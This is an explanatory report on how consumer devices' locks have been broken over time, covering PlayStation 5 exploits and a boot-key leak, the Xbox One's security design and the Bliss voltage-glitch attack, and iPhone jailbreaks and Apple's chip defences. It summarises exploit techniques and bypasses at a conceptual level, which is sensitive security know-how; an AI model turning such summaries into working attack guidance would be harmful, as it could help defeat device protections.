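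The next entry in the table depends on one owner's experience. Free bought a PlayStation 5 in summer 2025 and did not expect to be able to jailbreak it until the next decade. In February 2026 Free reluctantly updated to firmware 12.70 to download a new game, then left the console switched off from about 1 March. Sony had released that firmware two weeks before the download, according to Co's *PS5 Update 26.01-12.70.00.01 Released This February 12* (2026). It released 13.00 in mid-March, according to PlayStation LifeStyle's *PS5 Update Out Now for Base Console Feature* (2026). When Free next looked, someone had published an exploit for 12.70, and the console was still on that version because Free had turned off automatic updates.

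Relapse combined a browser flaw with a kernel flaw, much as the first PlayStation 4 jailbreaks had. Harper (2026), in *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here*, reports that it works on firmware 7.00 to 13.60, which covers several years of updates. TechSpot reported that it took less than a minute and that jailbroken consoles could run *Marvel's Wolverine*, released on 15 September. The timing probably helped, since Croft (2026), in *PS5's New Firmware Update Available to Download Now, Here's What It Does*, reported the rollout of 14.00 on the following day, so the game could hardly have required it.

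Before Relapse came out, Parreno suggested that a coming PlayStation 5 hack might be as substantial as Fusée Gelée. On its first day, Relapse may have worked on as many consoles as Fusée Gelée had. But it permanently stopped working on any PlayStation 5 that installed firmware 14.00, while Fusée Gelée kept working on early Switches whatever update they installed.

Excluding Byepervisor, which attacked a different layer, the lag at release has fallen from ten months to thirteen days. There are only five events, and they differ in how much they let an owner do. In *The Jailbreak Floodgates Are Opening for Sony's Playstation*, Hawking (2026) thinks the cycle is speeding up and wonders whether AI coding assistants are part of the reason.

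The table also shows each lag at its shortest, because a lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a method for newer firmware. Relapse's lag had grown from thirteen days to thirty-four by 20 October, when public jailbreaks still stopped at 13.60. Someone who decides to jailbreak a console on an ordinary day will usually face a longer lag than the table suggests. In July 2026, for instance, *Interest in PS5 jailbreak and piracy rises after PlayStation drops physical games* (Corsetti, 2026) described growing interest in jailbreaks, which still required older firmware.

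Hackers also kept working on the firmware they had already opened. On 14 October, *Le jailbreak de la PS5 franchit un cap décisif* (Matteo, 2026) reported a hypervisor exploit for firmware 13.60 that could let owners do more with Linux and homebrew. It helps owners who stayed on 13.60, but not those who updated to later firmware.

### The keys that leaked at the end of 2025

Around the turn of the year, somebody posted the PlayStation 5's boot ROM keys online, and several outlets reported that the console's security had been broken. Harper wrote in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* that the console had "essentially been cracked". Parker (2026) made the claim in the headline *PS5 Hardware Leak Just Made Console Jailbreaking Incredibly Easy*. The Independent on Saturday's *Sony hit by PlayStation 5 jailbreak leak online* (2026) called the keys "jailbreak codes"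 and said that consoles could now run other operating systems and competitors' games.

These accounts confuse the decryption key with the private signing key. Sony encrypts the PlayStation 5's start-up software so that outsiders cannot read it, and signs it so that the console can detect changes. The chip has to contain the decryption key because it decrypts the software at every start-up, but the private signing key can stay at Sony.

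The leaked keys are decryption keys, so a hacker can use them to read the code of the bootloader, the program that the boot ROM loads. If the hacker changes one instruction and encrypts the program again with the same key, the console will decrypt it but won't run it, because the program's hash will no longer match Sony's signature. Harper's article wrongly equates being able to decrypt the bootloader with being able to decide what the console runs.

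On the first Xbox, a decryption key was enough to replace the start-up program, and on the PlayStation 3 hackers recovered the signing key itself. The PlayStation 5 leak neither let hackers replace the start-up program nor gave them the signing key.

Reading the code still helps people find mistakes, as they did in the Switch's boot ROM. Feedbagel's *PlayStation 5 ROM Keys Leaked, Potentially Enabling Future Jailbreak Development* describes the leak in roughly this way, as making the bootloader easier to attack but not unlocking a console on its own.

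The press was right that Sony cannot undo the leak. The keys are burned into the processor, so Sony can change them only in consoles it has yet to build. Hackers can presumably keep decrypting new versions of the bootloader for existing consoles and compare them with old ones to see what Sony has fixed. If they find a mistake in the bootloader, Sony may be able to correct it with an update. But if the keys help them find one in the boot ROM, existing consoles would have a flaw that no update can fix, as early Switches do.

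The record so far suggests that such keys help less than the headlines implied. In November 2021, fail0verflow said it had obtained keys for decrypting PlayStation 5 firmware (The Verge, *A pair of PS5 hacks could be the first steps towards jailbreaking*, 2021). The first public kernel exploit came eleven months later and worked only on old firmware. Relapse came nine months after the second leak. Harper's later article presents Relapse as the culmination of work that the leak set off, and the leak may well have drawn more people to the console. But Relapse enters through the browser and the kernel, after the start-up checks have finished, so it does not need the leaked keys to run.

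### The owner who kept updating

An owner who had installed every PlayStation 5 update could not have used any of the breaks in the table on the day it came out. The console was past the last vulnerable version by ten months in October 2022, about half a year in May 2025, weeks or a few months in spring 2026, and thirteen days when Relapse came out on 29 September 2026.

The PS5's latest firmware came closest to being jailbroken in October, when a developer showed an apparent kernel exploit on version 14.10. Sony had released that version on October 1 (Co, 2026, *PS5 System Update 26.06-14.10.00 Rolled Out on October 1*). In *PS5 снова взломали. Последняя прошивка продержалась меньше трёх недель*, Antipov (2026) counted this as another break after less than three weeks, though it did not yet let anyone extract protected game files. But the developer had announced a discovery and not a usable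 method, as Schmurz (2026) pointed out in *PS5 : une nouvelle faille aurait déjà contourné les protections de Sony*, so an owner with up-to-date firmware had nothing to install.

Sony replaced PS5 firmware 14.10 with 14.20 on 21 October. It released 14.22 on 2 November (Kicevski, 2026, *PS5 Firmware 26.07-14.22.00 Is Available Now With Security Fixes*) and had released 14.40 by 3 December.

An owner whose firmware was too new to jailbreak could wait for a new exploit or buy another console. Wololo's 2022 post gave advice on finding a PlayStation 5 with firmware 4.03 or 4.50, and Hawking mentions people buying old consoles on eBay. At the end of September 2026, a new console from a shop would probably have worked, since most of the stock still had firmware that Relapse could break.

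## Why did the Xbox One last twelve years?

Microsoft released the Xbox One on 22 November 2013, and nobody publicly demonstrated full control of one until March 2026. Microsoft had protected it far better than its earlier consoles and had also given hackers less reason to attack it, since owners could run homebrew legally and play most of the games on a PC. It is hard to say how much of the twelve years each reason explains, but the breaks that did happen give some evidence.

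### What Chen's team built

Tony Chen began working on Xbox security in 2011, according to his Microsoft staff profile, *Tony Chen*. The Xbox 360 reset glitch appeared the same year. Chen says hackers had by then modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games. He worked with Microsoft's hardware team and the chip maker AMD on a custom processor for the Xbox One.

The designers trusted nothing outside that processor and, according to 3mdeb, assumed that an attacker had access to every pin on it. They aimed to make a modification cost $600, more than the console's launch price of $499.

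The most important addition was a security processor, a small separate core on the same chip as the main processor. It runs the boot ROM, enforces the anti-rollback fuses and records a hash of each start-up stage. Xbox One Research's *Platform Security processor (AMD PSP)*, a page by hobbyists who document the console, states that only code running on this core can use the console's keys. To open an encrypted game, the main system appears to send the start of the file to the security processor and get back the key for that file. A hacker who took over the operating system could therefore request the keys to individual games but could not copy the key that unlocks all of them.

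Even the security processor can't use every key all the time. Only the boot ROM can use the global key that protects the first start-up program, and once the boot ROM has finished, the key can't be used until the next restart. Later stages work the same way, each with access to only the keys it needs. A hacker who breaks a late stage, such as the part that runs apps, therefore can't use the most valuable keys.

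The keys also change between firmware versions. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), a conference abstract, says that breaking one version does not let a hacker decrypt or run later ones. The leaked PlayStation 5 keys probably have no such limit.

The processor decrypts a game and then encrypts it with a different key before writing it to working memory, so someone who tapped the memory lines would record only encrypted data. The operating system comes as a read-only file, which the console checks at every start and an update replaces whole. Restarting the console therefore restores Microsoft's version and would undo a change like the first Xbox's altered fonts.

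Finally, Microsoft separated games from everything else, which it had not done on the first Xbox. According to Xbox One Research, the console runs three operating systems, and a hypervisor keeps them apart. HostOS controls the hardware and passes data between the other two, SystemOS runs apps, and GameOS runs games. SystemOS and GameOS each run in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with no direct access to the rest of the console.

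### Collateral Damage

The separation got a public test in July 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released an exploit called Collateral Damage. It started from Game Script, an app in Microsoft's store, and used a kernel flaw to take over SystemOS. De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it worked on three firmware versions, on both the Xbox One and the newer Xbox Series X and Series S. The exploit depended on delicate timing, and the console crashed and restarted if the timing was off.

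This gave a hacker much less power than controlling the kernel of a PlayStation 4, because the hypervisor, HostOS and the games' own system were still intact. De Meo reports one developer's view that it was not a jailbreak, since Microsoft's developer mode already gave owners access to the same part of the console. But it let owners run unapproved programs in the console's normal mode, so it was a jailbreak in the broad sense, and it came almost ten years and eight months after launch.

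Signature checks still blocked some code after the exploit had worked. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes an attempt to run PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line program, on a console. Microsoft had signed PowerShell but not some of its components, which came from other companies, so those components would not load. The hobbyists got around this with another Microsoft-signed tool that could run code it was given. Microsoft soon patched the kernel flaw, removed the Game Script app from the store and blocked it.

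Also in July 2024, Xbox One Research released an exploit that bypassed the protection around games, using altered saved games for *Warhammer: Vermintide 2*. By running code inside that game, hobbyists could make the console open a second game and copy its decrypted files. Microsoft tightened the rules on opening a second game, but the hobbyists found another way that still worked on the next two firmware versions.

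A developer of Collateral Damage later wrote in crtasm's Hacker News thread, *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, that they had not expected anyone to reach unencrypted games from the app side of the console. But they doubted that Collateral Damage counted as a proper hack, because it never touched HostOS. People could now study Xbox One games on a computer, but Microsoft still controlled the layers that determine what the console itself will run.

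### Bliss

Lasting control of the whole console required a way into the boot ROM, which contains only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, all written by Microsoft. According to a summary of Markus Gaasedelen's talk in crtasm's thread, someone had to read that code off the silicon under an electron microscope, and the code has no bugs whatsoever. Nobody can be certain of that, but nobody seems to have published a bug in it.

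The remaining attack was fault injection, which Microsoft had prepared for. The boot ROM pauses for random lengths of time, so an attacker can't easily tell which instruction the chip has reached. Microsoft had also disabled the signals engineers normally use to follow a start-up. The code keeps a running hash of its steps, which will be wrong if the chip skips one. Some parts of the code run with restricted privileges, which limits the harm a glitch there can do.

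Gaasedelen presented a way through these defences at the RE//verse conference in March 2026 and named it Bliss. Gaasedelen couldn't observe the start-up directly, and so worked out the chip's progress from outside signs such as its power consumption. Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One* says this took campaigns of between 100,000 and several million automated restarts.

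Bliss requires two brief drops in voltage during the same start-up. The first makes the chip skip the step that turns on memory protection, which would otherwise confine each part of the boot ROM to its own area. The second disturbs the chip while it copies data from flash storage, where the owner can change it, and the chip then runs that data as though it were part of the boot ROM. This happens before the console checks any signature and before the keys become inaccessible.

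Each glitch works about 1% of the time, so both work together in about one attempt in 10,000. The Xbox 360's glitch worked about once in four attempts, making it 2,500 times as likely to succeed. An attacker on the Xbox One needs about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of success and about 23,000 for a 90% chance. If each attempt took one second, a figure chosen only for illustration, that would be almost two hours and a little over six hours. These estimates also assume that the attacker already knows the right timings, which took millions of restarts to find.

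When Bliss works, it defeats the entire design, because the separation between apps, games and HostOS depended on the boot ROM starting those layers correctly. *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* reports that an attacker can run unsigned code at every level, including the hypervisor, and decrypt both games and firmware. Microsoft cannot patch the weakness because it is in the silicon.

Most owners are no better off, however. TechSpot called Bliss the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, but it remains a laboratory demonstration. The summary in crtasm's thread suggests that someone could turn it into a modchip, though the console might then start slowly. If such a modchip cost an owner less than $600, these consoles would have missed Chen's target, no matter how many months of research the breach took.

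A modified console would also have trouble online. Xbox Live, Microsoft's online service, relies on attestation, in which a chip sends a server a signed statement of what software it is running. An owner who controls the boot ROM may be able to fake that statement. But the server can still identify the console as a 2013 model, so Microsoft could stop trusting that model or look for other signs of tampering.

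Bliss works only on the original model. Commenters in crtasm's thread who had watched the talk explain that Microsoft built anti-glitching circuits into the chip but didn't finish debugging them in time for the first consoles, so it turned them on only in later production runs. The console that lasted twelve years was therefore the weakest Microsoft made in that generation, and it lacked some of the intended protection against the attack that finally broke it.

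### How many people tried?

Hackers may not have cared much about the Xbox One, which is the main reason to doubt the engineering explanation. Anyone can register a developer account, restart an ordinary console in developer mode, and run emulators and other homebrew there. One commenter in crtasm's thread recalls a Microsoft developer saying in a talk that the company allowed this to split the hacking community, so that people who wanted homebrew had no reason to help people who wanted free games.

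Microsoft had seen hobbyists and pirates share a goal on the first Xbox. Steil describes how the company built one security system for that console to stop Linux, homebrew and copied games. The Linux developers who broke it had no interest in piracy, but pirates could also use each weakness they published. Sony had allowed Linux on the PlayStation 3, and that console's security, like the Xbox One's, lasted unusually long for its time.

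Developer mode only partly substituted for a jailbreak. It gave programs less memory, Microsoft asked for government identification and at one time a fee, and consoles banned from Microsoft's online services could not use it. Developer mode also did not help homebrew reach ordinary games, because the hypervisor controls which mode the console is in and the two modes share almost no files.

Pirates got nothing from developer mode, but they had little reason to hack the console either. Most of its games also came out on PC, often in better versions, and commenters could name only a few exceptions, such as *Halo 5* and a couple of *Forza* racing games. Kotaku notes that the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One two to one. So a hacker who broke the Xbox One had a smaller audience, and much of that audience could already get the same games elsewhere. One commenter concluded that hackers' lack of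 interest was the console's best protection.

"Nobody" is an overstatement, since at least one group cared enough to scrape away Xbox processors and map their circuits. But there is no count of how many people attacked the Xbox One or for how long. Without one, we can't tell whether the hypervisor lasted twelve years because it withstood many attacks or because few people examined it.

Other evidence depends less on how many hackers were looking for flaws. The Collateral Damage kernel exploit gave its users much less than a kernel exploit did on the PlayStation 4 because of how Microsoft had divided up the console, and more hackers wouldn't have changed that. Gaasedelen also had to combine two rare faults, while GliGli and Tiros had needed only one common one. So the Xbox One was a much harder target than the Xbox 360, but it might still have been hacked several years earlier if it had had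 the PlayStation 4's audience and no developer mode.

Microsoft did not need the Xbox One's lock to last forever. It stopped making the console in 2020, and the lock held for more than five years after that. Even the smaller break of 2024 came too late to have much effect on sales.

### The later models

Bliss does not work on the Xbox One S (2016), the Xbox One X (2017), or the Series X and Series S (2020). *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists protection against glitching as a feature of the One X. Commenters who watched Gaasedelen's talk say the One X also divides its security and reset functions between two cores. They think this makes later models harder to attack, although Bliss gives researchers a starting point.

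The Collateral Damage exploit worked on this whole family of consoles, but only on firmware that Microsoft replaced in 2024, and it got no further than SystemOS. Hobbyists could use it to install their own app packages on the Xbox One, but on a Series console the apps appeared in the menu and would not start. In August 2024 they suspected that Microsoft had removed an old test key from the newer machines.

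As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a break of the boot ROM or the hypervisor on any of these later models. In October, *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles, Xbox Says the One to Mod* (Barr, 2026) still described Xbox jailbreaks as something for the future. The One S has therefore gone more than ten years without a public method for full control, the One X nine, and the Series consoles six.

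These figures are also harder to interpret because people's motives for breaking the locks differ. Barr reports that efforts to break the PlayStation 5 surged after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. Microsoft has annoyed its customers less because it lets them turn the discs they already own into digital licences. Barr thinks Microsoft's next console, Project Helix, could be easier to modify than the PlayStation 5 because it is supposed to combine Xbox and PC gaming.

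## How has the iPhone's lock held since 2007?

Apple released the first iPhone on 29 June 2007, and hackers had a jailbreak within weeks. The first public jailbreak for iOS 26, which Apple released in September 2025, took 326 days to appear and worked only on iPhones from 2019 and 2020. By then nobody had released a jailbreak for the iPhone 16 or 17. Much of the change comes from defences that Apple built into its chips. But fewer people now publish jailbreaks, and it isn't obvious that Apple's engineering drove away everyone who stopped.

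### From weeks to years

Owners had a strong reason to break the first iPhone's lock, because Apple gave them no way to install other companies' programs. The lock was also weak, because until January 2008 the phone's apps ran with full privileges, and a flaw in one app could be enough to take over the whole system. In October 2007, owners could jailbreak their phones by visiting a website called JailbreakMe. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and hackers jailbroke the new version of the system the same month.

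The table gives the delay for selected versions of iOS, the iPhone's operating system. It leaves out tethered jailbreaks, which make the phone unable to start unless it's connected to a computer.

| Version | Released | First public jailbreak | Delay | iPhones covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone OS 1 | 29 June 2007 | July 2007 | within weeks | the original, then the only model |
| iPhone OS 2 | 11 July 2008 | July 2008 | under 3 weeks | including the new 3G |
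| iOS 6 | 19 September 2012 | 4 February 2013 | 138 days | 3GS to 5 |
| iOS 7 | 18 September 2013 | 22 December 2013 | 95 days | 4 to 5s |
| iOS 8 | 17 September 2014 | 22 October 2014 | 35 days | 4S to 6 Plus |
| iOS 9 | 16 September 2015 | 14 October 2015 | 28 days | 4S to 6s Plus |
| iOS 10 | 13 September 2016 | 22 December 2016 | 100 days | 6s and 7 |
| iOS 11 | 19 September 2017 | 25 December 2017 | 97 days | 5s to X |
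| iOS 13 | 19 September 2019 | 10 November 2019 | 52 days | 6s to X, through a boot ROM flaw |
| iOS 14 | 16 September 2020 | late February 2021 | over 5 months | XS to 12 (older phones had the boot ROM flaw) |
| iOS 15 | 20 September 2021 | 17 September 2022 | 362 days | 6s to X, through the same boot ROM flaw |
| iOS 17 | 18 September 2023 | 7 August 2026 | 1,054 days | XS to 15 |
| iOS 18 | 16 September 2024 | 7 August 2026 | 690 days | XS, XR, 11 and second SE |
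| iOS 26 | 15 September 2025 | 7 August 2026 | 326 days | 11 and second SE |

The delay grew unevenly. iOS 8 and 9 each lasted about a month, less than iOS 6 or 7. The last three rows all end on the same day because one tool, Lars Fröder's Dopamine 3.0, opened all three versions at once. The 326-day figure for iOS 26 comes from MacRumors' *iOS 26 Gets First Jailbreak Thanks to Dopamine* (2026). It is the shortest of the three delays only because iOS 26 is the newest version. Earlier tools opened parts of iOS 17 but gave owners much less than Dopamine 3.0 did.

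The last column has a clearer trend. Up to iOS 11, the first jailbreak for each version always covered the newest iPhone on sale. The iOS 14 jailbreak is the last in the table to do so. The first jailbreak for iOS 26 covered no iPhone newer than the second iPhone SE, from 2020. MacRumors lists the A12 and A13 as the supported chips, but the A12 iPhones can't run iOS 26, so only the A13 phones benefit. According to iClarified's *iPhone Jailbreak Guide* (2026), the iPhone 12 to 15 can be jailbroken only up to iOS 17.3.1, and the iPhone 16 and 17 not at all.

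Even an iPhone 11 owner could use Dopamine 3.0 only if they were well behind on updates. It supports nothing later than iOS 26.0.1, and Apple had released iOS 26.6 eleven days earlier, according to Apple's *About the security content of iOS 26.6 and iPadOS 26.6* (2026). Owners usually can't downgrade, because an iPhone will install an old version only while Apple still signs it, and Apple soon stops. This blocks downgrades as the Xbox 360's anti-rollback fuses did, except that Apple controls it from its own servers.

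Jailbreaks for the current firmware have almost disappeared. *tachy0n* (Siguza, 2025) describes what may be the last one, released in the tool unc0ver on 23 May 2020 for iOS 13.5, then the newest version. Apple had fixed the flaw in iOS 12 and accidentally brought it back in iOS 13. The developer of unc0ver found it by checking whether old flaws still worked, which Apple apparently had not done. A Google researcher identified the flaw within four hours of the release, and Apple patched it in nine days. Siguza wrote five years later that nobody had published another jailbreak for current firmware since.

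Jailbreaks also became less durable. Those in the table for iOS 6 to 9 were untethered, meaning they kept working after a restart. Most later ones stop working when the phone restarts, until the owner reactivates them with an app or a computer. In October 2026 researchers demonstrated an untethered jailbreak on the iPhone 18 Pro. WinFuture's *iOS 27-Hack* (2026) called it the first on current hardware since iOS 9.

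### What Apple built into the chips

On an early iPhone, a hacker with a kernel flaw could rewrite the kernel, including the code that checked signatures, as on the PlayStation 4. Each of Apple's later defences limited what a hacker could do with such a flaw. *The History of iOS Exploits*, by Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki, lists these defences and how jailbreakers responded to each. Both work for iVerify, which sells phone security, and their article argues that Apple relies too heavily on making attacks hard and does too little to detect them. Their opinions of Apple therefore call for caution, but their list of defences comes from a talk by another researcher, Jonathan Levin, and largely agrees with Apple's own documents.

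**Protected kernel code** arrived in 2016 with the iPhone 7's A10 chip. Apple's *Operating system integrity* explains that once the kernel has started, the memory controller blocks all writes to the region that holds the kernel's code. The hardware that enforces this then locks itself, so even the kernel can't switch it off. Jailbreakers could no longer rewrite the signature check, so they changed the kernel's data instead, which has to stay writable for the phone to work.

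**Pointer authentication** came in 2018 with the A12 chip in the iPhone XS. A pointer is a number that gives the memory address of something, such as the next piece of code to run. Attackers who can't add their own code can still overwrite pointers to make the phone run pieces of Apple's code in an order they choose. An iPhone pointer has 64 bits, more than an address needs, so the chip uses some of the spare bits for a short signature made with a secret key. It checks the signature before using the pointer, and a forged signature stops the program. Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki write that this largely stopped attackers from running code of their choice inside the kernel. Jailbreakers again resorted to changing data.

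**A protected layer for memory tables** came with the same chip. The kernel keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may read, change or run. An attacker who controls these tables can alter a program after it passes its signature check. Apple therefore let only a small, separate part of the kernel change the tables, so taking over the rest of the kernel was no longer enough to change them. On the A15 (introduced with the iPhone 13) and later chips, Apple replaced this layer with a monitor that has more privileges than the kernel, much like the PlayStation 5's hypervisor. A second component decides which code may run, and breaking it does not automatically break the monitor.

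The monitor stops Dopamine on newer phones. According to the developer's release notes, copied in NewReleases' *Dopamine 3.0*, there is no way past it from iOS 17.4 onward. The A12 and A13 chips still have the older layer, and hobbyists found a way around it that works up to iOS 26.0.1. So an iPhone 11 can be jailbroken on some versions of iOS where an iPhone 13 can't. The iPhone 12 is a partial exception to this explanation. It also has the older layer, but the hobbyists' method works only on the A12 and A13, so its support ends at iOS 17.3.1, as it does for the newer phones.

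**Memory Integrity Enforcement** came in September 2025 with the iPhone 17 and its A19 chip. The first three defences limit what attackers can do once they have corrupted the kernel's memory, while this one tries to stop them from corrupting it. The system gives each piece of memory a secret tag, and a program has to present the right tag to use that memory. If the tags don't match, the chip stops the program at once. Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* explains how this deals with buffer overflows and use-after-free flaws, which also opened several consoles:

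- Neighbouring pieces of memory have different tags, so the chip blocks an overflow as soon as it reaches the next piece.
- The system changes the tag when it reuses a piece of memory, so a program that has already given that memory up can't get back in with the old tag.

Apple found Arm's original memory tagging design, published in 2019, too weak. One of the design's settings reported a mismatch only after a delay, which gave attackers time to act.

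The tag is four bits long, so a blind guess would be right about once in 16 tries, which gives an attacker far better odds than the Xbox One's one in 10,000. An owner also doesn't mind crashing the phone, whereas spyware has to avoid attention. If one right guess were enough, 36 tries would give an owner a 90% chance of success. But an exploit probably needs several right guesses in a row, and the odds of getting three are one in 4,096. Apple also stores different kinds of data in different places, so a right guess may not reach anything useful.

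Apple's own attack team worked on the defence from 2020 to 2025 and could not get any of the earlier exploit chains it tested to work again. ElcomSoft, which sells investigators tools for copying data from phones, provides better evidence because it wanted the defence to fail. Afonin (2026), in *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26*, reports that the company's exploit works on older iPhones with iOS 26.0.1, but that on the iPhone 17 the chip shuts down the company's app as soon as it tries the exploit. Researchers working with AI have since got past the defence.

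Apple says it aimed this work mainly at mercenary spyware, the hacking software that companies sell to governments, whose exploit chains cost millions of dollars. An owner who wants to jailbreak a phone needs many of the same flaws, so runs into the same defence. As early as 2011, Germany's information security agency warned that the flaw behind a later version of JailbreakMe could also let criminals steal data from anyone who opened a malicious file. Apple closed the flaw ten days after the jailbreak came out.

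### Two flaws that no update can fix

None of these defences would help if an attacker controlled the phone before the defences started. Researchers have published two boot ROM flaws since 2019 that allow this.

A researcher known as axi0mX released checkm8, a boot ROM exploit, on 27 September 2019. It affects chips from the A5 to the A11, used in every iPhone from the 4S to the X. MacRumors' *Checkm8 Exploit Opens Door to Unpatchable Jailbreak* (2019) said it affected hundreds of millions of devices and called it the first public boot ROM exploit since the iPhone 4's in 2010. Apple could not fix it because the boot ROM is read-only.

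The 4S was almost eight years old by then, but the iPhone X was not yet two. Hobbyists released a jailbreak based on checkm8 six weeks later. That jailbreak's successor, palera1n, still works on the last version of iOS for the iPhone X, so owners of these phones don't need to refuse updates. They have to connect the phone to a computer after every restart to restore the jailbreak. On the iPhone 8 and X they also have to turn off the passcode and Face ID, which is a lot to give up on a phone in regular use.

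A team called Paradigm Shift published the second flaw, usbliter8, on 18 June 2026, after coordinating disclosure with Apple. It affects the A12 and A13 chips, found in the iPhone XS, XR, 11 and second SE. 9to5Mac's *New unpatchable exploit targets Apple devices with A12 and A13 chips* explains that the chip's USB controller can write incoming data to the wrong part of memory while the phone is in a recovery mode. An attacker holding the phone can then take over its start-up, skip the signature checks and load altered system software. The A13 was harder to attack because its boot ROM uses pointer authentication, but the team bypassed it.

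The exploit does not break the Secure Enclave, a separate processor that protects the passcode and the keys to the owner's data. That matters more to someone whose phone has been stolen than to an owner who wants to run unapproved software. However, Paradigm Shift thinks the flaw could also make the Secure Enclave easier to attack.

By June 2026 the oldest affected iPhones were nearly eight years old and the newest, the second-generation SE, was six. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years* points out that the iPhone 11 was still getting new versions of iOS and would get iOS 27. The A14 and later chips don't have the flaw. Nobody appears to have published a boot ROM exploit for the A14, which has been on sale since October 2020.

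TechSpot concludes that the two flaws together leave every iPhone from the 4S to the 11 open to a jailbreak that Apple can't patch. For the XS and 11, that was still only a possibility in August 2026, when iClarified described usbliter8 as a proof of concept that nobody had turned into a jailbreak. The Dopamine 3.0 jailbreak relied on other flaws. However, usbliter8 had been public for only seven weeks, and it needs a small separate computer because ordinary Macs and PCs can't send the right signals.

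### From hobbyists to spyware companies

For about the first ten years, iPhone hackers mostly shared what they knew. Siguza writes that until iOS 14 came out in 2020, public knowledge about attacking iOS was almost as good as private knowledge. An attacker who found a new flaw could often take the second half of the exploit from published work.

Before iOS 14, Apple mostly fixed individual flaws. With iOS 14 it began to break the techniques that many exploits shared. For example, it separated data that apps supply from the kernel's own records, so that attackers could no longer easily replace one with the other. When attackers used a harmless part of the system to reach their target, Apple hardened that part too. A working technique soon became worth more than a new flaw, and people stopped publishing techniques.

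Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki also give a financial explanation. They write that between about 2018 and 2020, both Apple and companies that sell exploits began hiring skilled iPhone hackers. One person could rarely find every flaw in a chain anymore, and anyone who did could sell the chain for millions of dollars, while publishing it would destroy its value. Owners can use a jailbreak only if it is public, so Apple gets the code on the same day and can start on a fix. A spyware company can keep the same flaws secret and use them until someone notices.

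The last person known to have found and published a full exploit chain alone was reportedly Linus Henze, at a 2022 conference. Later public jailbreaks reused flaws first found in attacks. Dopamine's support for iOS up to 16.6 relied on flaws used in a spying campaign called Operation Triangulation. TrollStore, which permanently installs unapproved apps but is not a full jailbreak, relied on a flaw used by Intellexa's Predator spyware. In 2026, researchers discovered two more sets of exploits in use, Coruna and DarkSword. By May, a test version of Dopamine was using DarkSword to jailbreak some older devices on iOS 17 and 18 (NewReleases' *Dopamine 2.5 Beta 3* lists them).

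The later rows of the table therefore partly measure how long spyware stayed hidden. Spyware was breaking the lock on iOS 17 long before hobbyists could, so the lock held against everybody for less than the 1,054 days listed. Siguza noted in May 2025 that there was still no public kernel exploit for iOS 17 or 18, while Apple's security notes kept listing flaws that attackers had already used.

The change was probably more gradual than iVerify's account suggests. Hobbyists had depended on other people's discoveries for years. Afonin's *Jailbreaking iOS 11 And All Versions Of iOS 10* describes several jailbreaks that all used one exploit published by a Google researcher, and it already blamed the money offered for flaws for making jailbreaks scarcer. *Remember the last big jailbreak news?* (Sophos, 2021) reports that the iOS 14 jailbreak of February 2021 also started from a flaw already in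 the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Some hobbyists are still active. Dopamine 3.0 still uses DarkSword or a cleaner version of it, but its release notes credit individual developers with the two methods that get past Apple's memory-table defences. One developer goes by alfiecg24 and is presumably the "Alfie" whom Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki had already named as a rare exception.

### Beaten, bought or no longer interested?

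Apple made the iPhone's lock too hard for a few people working in their spare time to break, but spyware companies, which had customers to fund the work, could still break it on phones before the iPhone 17. Coruna covered iOS 13 to 17, and DarkSword worked on iOS 18. The iPhone 17 may be different, since ElcomSoft had money and motive and still failed, at least with the exploits it had in April 2026.

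"Bought" is also partly right, though it suggests something more sinister than a job offer. Siguza mentions rumours of having been paid to stay silent, but says life got in the way. The larger effect may have been on beginners, whom nobody was trying to hire. Many of the best iPhone hackers taught themselves as teenagers from what others had published, and Frielingsdorf and Krzywicki think a beginner now has almost no way in.

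Interest is the hardest of the three to measure. In February 2013, owners downloaded the iOS 6 jailbreak more than seven million times in four days. Apple has since added many of the features they wanted, such as quick settings, other companies' keyboards, home-screen widgets and freely placed icons, all of which jailbroken iPhones had years earlier. Since 2015, anyone with some technical skill has been able to install their own apps without paying for a developer account. European Union rules have also forced Apple to allow other app stores there, and Bada (2026), in *La renaissance du jailbreak*, asks who still needs a jailbreak now that the rules have partly opened the iPhone. Fear of the law is a less likely reason for the decline, because the United States has exempted phone jailbreaking since 2010.

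Fewer interested owners would mean fewer people looking for flaws, which could well explain some of the delay but can't easily explain the gap between chips. iPhone 13 owners presumably want much the same things from a jailbreak as iPhone 11 owners, and Fröder has already written most of the software that would provide them. Dopamine 3.0 can even run on a simulated newer iPhone with a test version of iOS 27, but on a real one it works only up to iOS 17.3.1, because nobody has published a way past the monitor.

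## What do vendors do after a break, and how many owners escape?

When hackers break a lock, the maker can still limit how many owners benefit. It can fix the flaw, redesign the chip, pay people who find flaws to report them privately, ban modified devices from its online services, or go to court. None of these measures reliably undoes a break, but most owners' devices have stayed locked. Even around 2010, when jailbreaking an iPhone was fairly easy, only about one owner in ten had done it. Today the share is probably well below one in a hundred.

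### Patches and anti-rollback fuses

How much a patch achieves depends on where the flaw is. Nintendo released Switch firmware 7.0.0 in January 2019, and hackers defeated it in four hours, according to Nintendo Life's *Nintendo Switch Firmware 7.0.0 Already Hacked Just Four Hours After Going Live* (2019). They already controlled the boot ROM on early consoles, so an update could only make them adapt their tools.

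A patch worked much better on the Switch 2, which Nintendo released in June 2025. In October 2026 the developer Sammy Hajhamid, known as pepsipu, presented a jailbreak for it that used only software flaws. Nintendo closed the most important flaw about a month later with firmware 23.5.0, as Müller reports in *Nintendo schließt entscheidende Lücke*. Hackers can apparently still run code inside certain games, including *Civilization VII*, but can no longer reach the rest of the system. Owners who skipped the update keep the jailbreak, and Nintendo can't take back the game data they already copied.

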